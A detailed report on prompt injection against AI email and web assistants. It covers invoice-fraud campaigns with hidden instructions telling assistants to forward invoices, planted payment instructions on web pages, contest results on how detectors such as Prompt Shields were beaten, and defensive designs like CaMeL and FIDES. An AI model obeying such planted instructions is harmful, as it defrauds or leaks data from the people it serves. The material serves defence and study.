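A signature counts every message that matches its pattern, including messages its designers did not mean to catch. If Microsoft had published the raw total, news sites could have reported more than a million prompt injections in a day. Even on the quiet Sunday, the signature matched more than twice as many messages as Defender later caught as injection attempts in four weeks. Microsoft does not state how many messages its researchers read, so the flagged mail may have contained a few real injections.

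Defender's newer count is probably much more accurate, because Defender uses a language model to help judge what a message is meant to do. To check that, an outsider would need to know how many of the almost 10,000 detections a person had reviewed and how many of those were genuine.

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million retail-themed phishing emails that contained hidden text. This total should be read with the same care, because these emails also targeted spam filters.

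### What security firms count as prompt injection

Firms also use the term "indirect prompt injection" differently. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" for emails that try to make an assistant act, which most researchers would call indirect. It uses "indirect" only for hidden text meant to make an AI email filter judge a malicious message harmless.

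Hidden text in an email may contain no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott, who work for Sublime, describe phishing emails padded with text from an Adidas newsletter or a romance novel. The senders hoped that the harmless material would outweigh the signs of fraud. A company that counts such emails as attacks on its assistant will greatly overestimate the danger.

In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott wrote that this padding was the kind of injection they saw most often. They put the kind that makes headlines at less than 1 per cent, without saying of what total. They considered attacks on AI agents that manage mailboxes "mostly proof of concept" and expected few real ones until such agents became common. Wescott told IT Brew of "a few dozen" unique cases of padding in a single week and said "We did not see it work."

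It can be hard to tell what a sender intended even after reading the message. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, describes a phishing campaign that sent Gmail users false warnings about expiring passwords. The emails also contained hidden text, which Apostol calls a "possible" injection. If it was one, its likely target was automated security analysis rather than the recipient's assistant.

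### Emails written for assistants

On 22 October 2026 Sublime observed a campaign that did address assistants (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). The emails went mainly to financial controllers and demanded about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company. The fraudsters posed as the founder or chief executive of the controller's own company, made up an earlier email conversation and offered a discount that was about to expire.

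The emails also contained a hidden instruction for any assistant reading the mailbox to forward the message and its invoice, apparently to the company's own accounts department. A rule that lets an assistant write only to colleagues would have allowed this, and the department would have received the invoice from a trusted sender. A hold on payments to new accounts would still have helped.

Sublime tested the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the message. Trent reports no case of a real company's assistant forwarding the invoice.

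The phishing email that Barracuda described on 7 October could make an assistant present it as urgent. It also looked like internal correspondence, because the sender's address matched the recipient's. According to Mascellino, Barracuda also described an invoice email that told the assistant to add a false priority task about changing a supplier's payment details, so attackers have already tried something close to the accounts clerk's case. Mascellino reports what these emails could make an assistant do, but gives no example of an assistant doing it.

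Nor was the idea new that October. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails in July 2025.

Two other warnings seem to have no publicly confirmed case of an assistant complying with injected instructions. *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?*, from KnowBe4, which sells security training and email protection, concerns injections that get round an assistant's safeguards to reach the data in an inbox. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, warned in October 2026 that hidden instructions in phishing emails could change how an assistant behaves. ClawBeat's *Using an AI Agent Makes You a Sucker for Phishing Emails* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a Futurism article about that warning, names no victim.

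### How an attempt became a loss

Attackers also plant instructions in web pages. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documents two campaigns. In one, a page disguised as software documentation contained instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence key. In the other, a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained instructions for agents to treat it as the genuine DeBank site.

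Zscaler built its own agent and tested both sites with 26 models. The agent could make payments in an isolated environment with no real money and no spending limit. Four models, two from Meta and two from Google, paid for the key. In tests without the payment tool, two models accepted the false DeBank site in some conditions, but none did when the agent could compare it with the real site.

These tests show that the instructions could work on some models, but not that any customer's agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than those requested on the page, and Zscaler suspects that the payments came from earlier scams. Human visitors to the page were also asked to pay, so even a payment of the right size could have come from a person. Zscaler nevertheless wrote that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact".

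Some later accounts claimed or implied more than Zscaler had reported. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* reads as if real agents had paid. An entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". The monitor marks that summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view, but anyone counting incidents from the monitor would still record a loss that Zscaler never reported. By contrast, Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) made clear that the results came from Zscaler's own sandboxed tests.

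Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also seen planted instructions in real web pages. Its article about them includes a notice that AI agents should not follow the quoted examples. An automated web search for instructions to AI would probably count the article as an attack.

### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell tools for planting instructions. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that Proofpoint found such tools for sale in July 2026, some from about $150 a month. Sellers advertised tools for making malicious emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint also described tests of a PDF meant to make an AI agent find spreadsheets and send them out.

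An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but it is poor evidence that the product works. Several of the techniques were still experimental, and Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using them widely. But a criminal could profit from a $150 monthly subscription even if the tool almost always failed, because one paid invoice of $88,000 would cover the subscription for more than 48 years.

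### Known losses

There is very little evidence of actual losses. Microsoft knew of no real attack that had used EchoLeak, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. Addison (2026), writing for the security firm Darktrace in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email*, counts a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection but names none of them. The article's two examples are a technique for manipulating AI web browsers and a flaw in ChatGPT that OpenAI has since fixed.

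Addison also reports a 90 per cent rise since late 2025 in the number of customer deployments showing signs of possible injection. Addison does not give the starting number, so the rise could be from 10 to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. Addison also acknowledges that Darktrace cannot always attribute a case with certainty.

A company can therefore be fairly sure that attackers are attempting injections, but it cannot reliably estimate its likely loss. This weakens the case for expensive protection that works only against injections. The case for confirming new bank details or restricting access to over-shared folders remains nearly as strong, because those measures also protect against ordinary fraud and stolen passwords.

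### Why a successful attack might go unseen

The small number of confirmed victims may partly reflect how hard these attacks are to notice. Addison points out that, unlike ordinary phishing, which has to attract the employee's attention, an email with a planted instruction only has to sit in the inbox looking harmless. If the assistant then leaves the email out of the sources it lists, as in EchoLeak, the employee has no reason to look for it.

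A successful deception can also look like another crime. If an accounts clerk pays the wrong bank account, the company will discover an invoice fraud. Its bank and the police may record it as one without asking whether the clerk read the attacker's email or the assistant's summary of it.

A delay between an attack and its effect can also hide the connection between them. Microsoft gives a hypothetical case in which a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. Weeks later, the manipulated assistant strongly recommends a particular supplier, and the company signs a contract worth millions.

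Even if an investigator suspected Copilot, they might be unable to repeat the attack, because Microsoft keeps changing Copilot's protections. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. A failed test in December would not prove that Copilot had ignored the same email in October. The investigator would need a record of what Copilot retrieved and did at the time, and Microsoft controls much of that record.

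### Why sellers might overstate the threat

Most of the firms reporting these attacks sell protection against them. Sublime announced its product against email injections on 21 October 2026, observed the invoice campaign the next day and published its report on 26 October. This timing does not make the report false, but a new detector will find things that nobody was looking for before, and the resulting rise in reports can look like a rise in attacks.

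Sellers also have a reason to publish the number of attempts, which is the largest of the four counts and the easiest for them to collect. Microsoft sells both the filter, Defender, and the assistant, Copilot, so a large number of blocked attempts helps it sell Defender, but publishing the number of successful attempts would damage Copilot.

Some of the firms' statements deserve more weight because they run against the firms' commercial interest. Bertiger and Wescott played down attacks on mailbox agents, Proofpoint did not claim wide exploitation, and Addison admitted that there were few confirmed victims. Microsoft explained that the invisible-character spike was ordinary phishing, when it could have presented the spike as a wave of attacks on AI.

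### Reporting that would settle the question

Mail providers could make their totals much more useful by also publishing how many messages they scanned, how many customers received an injection, and how many separate campaigns were involved. They should also count instructions meant for an assistant separately from text meant to fool a filter. With customers' permission, a provider could estimate how many injections get past its filter by having people check a random sample of delivered mail. Injections are so rare, though, that the sample would have to be very large or concentrate on suspicious messages.

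Counting how often assistants follow injected instructions is harder, and only the assistant's maker can do it at scale. When a filter identifies a new campaign, the maker could search for earlier copies and check whether the assistant retrieved any of them. It could then check whether the assistant sent a message, opened a file or repeated a false detail as instructed. Microsoft runs the mail service, the filter and Copilot for many of the same customers, and Google runs both Gmail and Gemini, so each may already hold most of the records it needs. Neither appears to have published such a count.

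After fixing a flaw, a maker could also report how far back it searched its logs and whether an attack would have appeared in them. A statement of "no evidence of exploitation" is much more informative if the logs cover the whole period in which the flaw existed and record the route the data would have taken.

To improve the evidence on losses, the most useful change would be for banks, insurers and police to add a question to their existing invoice fraud forms asking whether an AI assistant summarised or acted on the message before anyone paid. Victims often would not know, but companies that log what their assistant retrieved could answer. Even a few hundred answers would be better evidence than any figure published so far.

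## Whether models and filters can recognise planted instructions

If software could reliably tell a planted instruction from the rest of an email, assistant makers and mail providers could provide most of the defence. Employers would have less reason to restrict what an assistant can open, and employees would have less reason to check its answers. Developers have tried to do this by marking outside text, training models to rank instructions by source, and running classifiers on text before the model reads it.

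### Marking outside text

Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, changes the model's context in two ways. It alters the outside text so that it looks different from everything else, and it adds a standing instruction never to obey text that looks like that. Microsoft describes three versions:

- Delimiting places a random marker before and after the outside text. An attacker who cannot guess the marker cannot easily fake the end of the email and continue as if the user were writing.
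- Datamarking repeats a special symbol throughout the text, for instance between every two words, so that a sentence deep inside a long document still carries the mark.
- Encoding converts the text into a standard code that the model can read but that does not resemble ordinary writing.

A developer can add any of these to an existing model without retraining it. But the model then has to do the user's task on altered text, and a weak model may summarise an encoded email badly. The rule against obeying marked text is also an instruction, which the model may fail to follow.

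### Training models to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training the model to rank instructions. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a web page or a tool's output. Some training examples contain a conflict, such as an email that tells the model to abandon the user's request. The model learns to answer as if it had never read the conflicting instruction.

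In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2025) separated the user's request from outside text more strictly. Their software puts the two in separate sections, using reserved markers that it deletes from any incoming text. They then trained a model on examples where the outside section contained planted instructions and the correct answer ignored them. A later method, SecAlign, gives the model two answers for each example, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the planted instruction, and trains it to favour the first. Meta SecAlign is a 70-billion-parameter model trained in this way.

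Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on realistic scenarios in which another program generated attacks aimed at sensitive information. The training reduced the success rate of one adaptive attack in an email scenario from 99.8 per cent against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5, according to figures reported by SecurityWeek. Google has since replaced both models.

A model can rank text by source only if it keeps track of the source. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that models identify the source partly by how a passage sounds, so an attacker who writes like the user may still get the user's authority.

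### Classifiers and other detectors

Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. The classifier only labels text, so the assistant's developer has to decide whether to block what it flags. Microsoft also sells Prompt Shields to companies that build their own assistants. Google builds its own injection classifiers into Gemini.

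Researchers have tried two other kinds of detector. One is an "LLM judge", a general-purpose language model instructed to look for injections. The other is Microsoft's TaskTracker, which compares the assistant's internal activity before and after it reads the outside text. A large change suggests that the assistant has taken on a task other than the user's.

Every detector needs a threshold. If the developer sets it low, the detector catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

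### A contest on a simulated email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people tried to beat Spotlighting, Prompt Shields, TaskTracker and an LLM judge. Most of the core organisers worked at Microsoft. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025.

Each participant wrote an email to a simulated employee, whose assistant could search a mailbox and send messages. The employee made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary of the ten latest emails. To succeed, the attacker's email had to reach the model's context, get past the defence, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. In the hardest setting, that message had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

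The contest was an adaptive attack, a test in which the attacker knows the defence and keeps adjusting to it. The organisers told participants which defence they faced and how it worked. After each submission, participants learned which steps had succeeded, and failed attempts carried no penalty. Participants could not see the assistant's answer, its standing instructions or the exact markers that Spotlighting used.

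In the first round, fewer than 1 per cent of submissions succeeded. The results in the table are less reassuring. The first column of figures covers the hardest setting with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the second averages all the first-round settings, and the last comes from a replay of first-round attacks that had made the assistant try to send an email.

| Defence | Teams that eventually beat it | Average tries before a team's first success | Attacks detected in the replay |
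|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60–68% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99% |
| All together | 17% | – | 99.8% (detectors only) |

The success rate was low per submission but high per team because teams failed many times before they found something that worked. The low rate per submission is reassuring for a company facing careless mass mailings, but the rate per team is more relevant for a company facing a determined attacker.

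Microsoft's Prompt Shields did worst of the detectors. The organisers worked for Microsoft, which makes the result more credible, though the company has had time to improve the classifier since. The LLM judge did much better but, according to Abdelnabi and colleagues, at a much higher cost. That matters to a maker that would have to run it on every email its assistant retrieves.

Attacks that evaded the detectors also worked less often. About 19 per cent of the submissions that a detector flagged had made the assistant try to send an email, compared with 4 per cent of those that went undetected. Instructions direct enough to make the model comply were apparently easier to detect, and disguising them made them less effective.

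When the other model in the contest, Microsoft's small Phi-3, was defended with Spotlighting and its context contained many emails, almost no attack succeeded, but perhaps only because the model could not cope with the altered text. A defence can block injection by leaving the assistant unable to read its emails, so tests also need to measure whether the assistant still does its job.

GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack when the employee asked about only two emails, and easier to attack when the context held ten. OpenAI had trained it with the instruction hierarchy, so this training may work less well in a long context. If so, asking for a summary of the whole morning's mail is riskier than asking for a summary of one message.

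### The second round

For the second round, the organisers updated the detectors, added defensive instructions and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. Nobody got past the full set of defences around GPT-4o-mini. This is the contest's best result for recognising planted instructions, and it supports using several different detectors together.

However, the round lasted only five weeks. It used only the two settings in which the employee asked for a summary of recent mail, so nobody tried to steal the profit forecast through the stronger defences. The organisers also made all their changes at once, so they cannot say which helped most.

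The attackers improved too. When the organisers ran the original Prompt Shields on the second-round attacks, it detected 42.5 per cent of them, down from 60.4 per cent of the first-round attacks. The updated version detected 48.7 per cent of the second-round attacks. A company that buys a classifier based on last year's detection rate should expect a lower rate against attackers who have studied it.

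### Why fixed tests give better scores

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed its attacks on models that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, 47 per cent against GPT-5 mini, 32 per cent against Meta SecAlign and about 23 per cent against GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On earlier benchmarks, attacks had succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign and at most 0.2 per cent against GPT-5 in tests of agents.

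Those benchmarks typically contain between 100 and 1,000 attacks built from fixed templates, and a model or classifier can learn to reject the template. Many of the contest's attacks read like ordinary work email. One successful attack was a friendly note that appeared to come from a colleague who needed a small favour.

Google's researchers also found that basic defences greatly reduced the success of simple attacks on Gemini but worked less well against adaptive ones, according to SecurityBrief US. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences it tested, many of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

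The scores have improved with newer models. In a later version of their paper, Abdelnabi and colleagues had an AI model write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked in the contest. Ten succeeded against GPT-5.2 and 90 against GPT-5.4-mini. Nobody revised the failed attacks, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. The gap between the two models suggests that an assistant's maker may lose some protection by using a smaller model to save money on routine summaries.

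### What the makers report

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. About one in 35 indirect attacks worked, compared with one in 10,000 direct attacks. The indirect score is the relevant one for an assistant that reads mail from outsiders.

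OpenAI had published similar figures for its GPT-5.6 models in August. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. GPT-6 Sol would be a modest improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI used the same tests for both. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that these percentages measure success in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

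Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also shows that attacks are more likely to succeed when the attacker keeps trying. VentureBeat reports that, in one setting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Anthropic tested four kinds of agent and reported them separately, so a figure for one kind is a poor guide to the others.

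These results from OpenAI and Anthropic are not comparable, because each company chose its own attacks and tasks. An outside test is a better basis for comparison. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but some attacks may still succeed against a model with a record score. Zou and colleagues and Bazinska and colleagues also reported public contests on indirect injection in 2026. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, neither contest put external defences around the models, so the results apply to models without the filters and fixed rules of a product such as Copilot.

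### A small success rate over many attempts

Suppose that an attack works 0.1 per cent of the time, a far lower rate than any of OpenAI's figures for indirect injection. If an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the probability that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, each with success rate *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

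If each attempt has a 2.87 per cent chance of success, as GPT-6 Sol's score implies, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent attempts and about a 95 per cent chance in 100.

Real attempts are not independent, though. If they had been in Anthropic's test, a 17.8 per cent success rate would have produced at least one success in about 86 per cent of cases after ten attempts, and in practically every case after 200. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6 per cent, which suggests that every attack failed on some tasks while attacks on others succeeded quickly. An attacker who resends the same failed email may also get the same result each time, while one who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

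A thousand strange emails to one company would probably alert someone, but a criminal could send one email to each of 1,000 companies. Each company would face a 0.1 per cent risk, while the criminal would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one victim.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

A public test in 2026 gave a more encouraging result. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the test, in which anyone could email an assistant called Fiu and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. Its defence against injection was a few lines of instructions telling it never to act on an email by revealing credentials, changing its own files, running code or sending data out.

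More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails. Some posed as administrators or invented an emergency, and several wrote in languages other than English, but the secrets never leaked. Irarrázaval could see in the model's reasoning that it referred back to the instructions, and was less worried about prompt injection afterwards.

The 6,000 emails were neither independent nor typical of real attacks. If they had been, the absence of any successful attack would put the true success rate below about 0.05 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. For part of the test, Fiu read emails in batches, so obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. Irarrázaval later gave each email a fresh context. Around the 500th email, Fiu saved a note that the volume suggested an organised security exercise. A workplace assistant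 that reads one planted instruction among dozens of genuine emails does not have these signs of an attack.

The attackers also had little chance to learn from their attempts. Fiu could reply, but Irarrázaval had told it not to because replies cost too much, so people usually could not tell how close they had come to succeeding. They sent about three emails each on average. In LLMail-Inject, the teams that beat the LLM judge needed about 500 tries on average, with feedback after each one. Irarrázaval thinks that a long exchange of emails would be more dangerous than the same number of single attempts, and that a smaller model might have done worse.

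The test shows that a strong model with a clear rule can protect a named secret from a large crowd of mostly casual attackers. An employer has a harder job because it cannot list every confidential fact in its mailboxes, and it wants the assistant to use those facts in its answers. The test also measured only leaks, not whether an email could have made Fiu give its owner a false account number.

### False alarms in a million emails

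Most of the messages a mail filter holds can be harmless, because almost all the mail it examines is harmless. Suppose a company receives a million emails, ten of which contain planted instructions. Its filter holds 90 per cent of the malicious messages and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, which amounts to nine malicious messages and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 of the held messages is malicious, even though the filter is right about 99.9 per cent of all mail.

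A company with 1,000 employees who each get 40 emails a day would receive a million emails in 25 working days. Its administrators would have to review about 40 harmless messages a day to find nine attacks over those five weeks. After so many false alarms, they could easily release a real attack out of habit.

Catching more attacks would hardly help, because a filter that caught all ten would still hold the same 1,000 harmless messages. For half of the held messages to be malicious, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. The example also overstates how common attacks are, because Microsoft's published totals imply far fewer than ten in a million.

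Few published tests are large enough to measure such low rates. For LLMail-Inject, the organisers first set each detector to flag less than 5 per cent of harmless text, which could mean almost 50,000 false alarms in a million emails. In the replay they used stricter settings and had no false alarms on their synthetic harmless emails. But they calibrated the detectors on only 300 such emails, and a detector that flags none of 300 could still flag about 1 per cent of a larger sample, or 10,000 in a million. A company choosing a filter should therefore ask how often it flags ordinary business mail, as well as how many attacks it catches.

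An assistant's maker can reasonably use a stricter threshold inside the assistant than a mail provider can at the gateway, because a message that the assistant wrongly ignores is still in the employee's mailbox.

### Instructions in ordinary mail

False alarms are hard to avoid because business email is full of instructions. Colleagues ask each other to send files, confirm dates and update records, and an attacker can ask for the same things in the same words. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that future detectors should rely less on wording and more on context. Such a detector would check whether the instruction addresses the employee or the assistant, which actions fit the current task, and whether the employee requested the action the assistant is about to take.

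These questions would help against exfiltration, because emailing a profit forecast to a stranger does not fit a request for a summary. They help much less when the harm is a false answer. LLMail-Inject counted an attack as successful only if the assistant sent an email, so its detection rates do not cover summaries that repeat an attacker's claims. In Forcepoint's follow-up test, emails that contained no commands to the AI got false amounts and dates into summaries, so a detector of instructions would have had nothing to detect. In the invoice example, the clerk asks which accounts to pay, and the attacker's email supplies an account number. The assistant's answer fits the request, and the only way to find the error is to compare the number with the supplier's real one.

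## Whether an assistant can be built so that a planted instruction does no harm

Developers may be able to make a planted instruction harmless even if the software does not recognise it. They can assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and use fixed rules outside the model to limit what an outsider's text can influence. These rules do not depend on an email's wording, so an attacker gains nothing by writing a more convincing one.

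Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so their designs restrict what an agent can do.

### Six design patterns

Developers can combine the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe:

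- **Action selector:** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service bot can send a link to an order, for example, but never reads the order.
- **Plan-then-execute:** The model commits to its steps before it reads any outside text. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and write one email. A planted instruction in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.
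- **Map-reduce:** A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no to whether a file is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself wrongly classified but cannot affect how the assistant treats the other files.
- **Dual LLM:** A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the results by name without seeing them, and ordinary software fills in the contents when a tool runs.
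- **Code-then-execute:** The model writes its whole plan as a short program, which can call tools and quarantined models.
- **Context minimisation:** The software removes text from the context once it has served its purpose. This mainly helps against attacks in the user's own request.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) is the oldest of these proposals to separate planning from reading.

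Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to remain nearly as useful if it plans in advance or uses the Dual LLM pattern, because an outsider's text should rarely determine which steps it takes. However, a planted instruction could still change the contents of a step the user asked for. For instance, if the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, the assistant might hide confidential details in the reply.

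### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, adds a check on the contents of each step. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the weakness in the Dual LLM pattern that CaMeL fixes. In his example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address.

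CaMeL handles a request in five steps, according to Willison and to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When the program needs a detail from outside text, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
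4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value derived from an email keeps the email's tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

In Willison's example, the user asks the assistant to send a reminder to Bob, whose address is in the latest email. The privileged model writes the subject and body from the request, so the email cannot change them. The address comes from the email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. The policy could allow sending to an address the user already trusts and require approval for an unfamiliar one.

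### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system from Microsoft researchers. Information-flow control is an older security method in which software labels data and tracks where it goes. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

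When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. Suppose the clerk and a buyer may read a contract, and the clerk and a supplier may read an email. Only the clerk may read a summary of both, since {clerk, buyer} ∩ {clerk, supplier} = {clerk}.

FIDES can then enforce two rules before a tool runs:

- The assistant may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to the decision and supplied the details.
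- It may send data only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers.

A company can relax the rule on trusted data for particular details. For example, it might require a trusted recipient but allow the message to contain text from the web.

Under these rules, an ordinary agent that reads one outside email could not take any consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable that the planning model cannot see. If the next step depends on the text, a quarantined model can answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer based on untrusted text, because one bit of information is too little to carry an instruction.

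### The invoice email under these rules

Suppose the accounts clerk asks such an assistant to pay the invoices due this week. The planning model writes a plan to find the invoices, extract the supplier, amount and account number from each, and make the payments. The quarantined model then reads the attacker's email, follows the instruction in it, and returns the attacker's account number as the supplier's. The software has labelled that number untrusted, so the payment rule blocks the transfer. If the plan takes account numbers from the company's supplier register instead, the attacker's email does not affect the payment.

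The same system can also stop an attempt to steal contracts. The clerk did not ask for contracts, so the plan contains no step to fetch them. Even if the clerk had asked for a reply that quoted a contract, the attacker would not be among the contract's permitted readers.

But in the original example, the clerk asks only which payments are due and to which accounts, so the assistant does not pay or send anything. Costa and colleagues do not apply their rules to its answer because they treat answers to the user as inconsequential. They acknowledge that an email can still manipulate the quarantined model, for instance into writing an empty summary. The clerk could therefore get the same false account number as before and send money to it through the bank's website.

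FIDES labels its final answer, so an assistant could still mark the account number as coming from an outside email. The maker could also apply the integrity rule to answers, but then the assistant could not tell the clerk what any supplier had written.

### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Researchers weigh security against usefulness by counting both the attacks that succeed and the tasks an agent completes. Most use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo puts planted instructions where an outsider's text would normally appear, then checks whether the agent has taken an action such as sending an email or moving money. A summary that only misleads the user would usually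 not count as a successful attack. *AgentDojo* also notes that its attacks were relatively simple.

In Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without fixed rules, and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was a real injection. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

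| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text reversed much of the drop in completed office tasks that the rules had caused, though FIDES still completed about a fifth fewer of these tasks than the unprotected agent. Using a better model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41 to 68 per cent.

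### AgentSys, ROPE and SPILLWAY

Researchers proposed several designs in 2026 to reduce the loss of usefulness. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a main agent specifies what it needs from a tool, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's output and returns only those details, so the main agent never sees the original text. If the worker proposes a further action with outside effects, another model checks it.

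AgentSys is less strict than CaMeL or FIDES. Its main agent accepts any response in the correct data format (JSON), even if the fields differ from those it asked for. A text field can also contain an instruction, and no rule checks the main agent's own tool calls. AgentSys could therefore pay money into a false account whose number a worker agent had extracted from an email. When another AI kept refining the attacks, their success rate rose from 0.78 to 2.06 per cent overall, and reached 6.94 per cent in banking.

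*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read outside text and change its plan, but checks the sensitive details of each action. Before the task starts, a model reads the user's request and chooses a rule for each of these details. For example, a payee's account may have to appear in the request, in a message from a sender the user named, or in the user's protected records. A fixed check then compares the proposed account with those sources.

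Rewording an attack does not defeat ROPE's check, because changing the text around a false account number does not change where the number came from. When an AI rewrote each attack over six rounds, it made almost no difference. Of the 51 attacks that had succeeded in tests with fixed attacks, 23 caused harm only through the agent's reply to the user, and 21 put harmful content, such as a phishing link, in a message to a legitimate recipient.

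*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes software that doesn't need a model to choose rules for each task. The software accepts a destination if the user named it or if a tool returned it in a structured field, such as an email's sender field. An account number that appears only in the body of an email fails this check. A second model can reconsider some refusals, but not if the destination was in text that the software had already removed as a likely instruction.

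One of SPILLWAY's removal rules deletes claims that a payee's account has changed, together with the new number. In the invoice example, this would stop a fraudulent notice from reaching the model if its wording matched the rule, but it would also hide a genuine notice.

SPILLWAY's formal guarantee covers only attackers who can write free text and nothing else. Anyone who sends an email also supplies the sender address, so SPILLWAY may allow a reply to the attacker. Unlike FIDES, it does not check whether the recipient is allowed to read the contents. Lim and colleagues tested this situation with 126 attacks on one model. Only one attack worked on the unprotected agent, and SPILLWAY stopped it.

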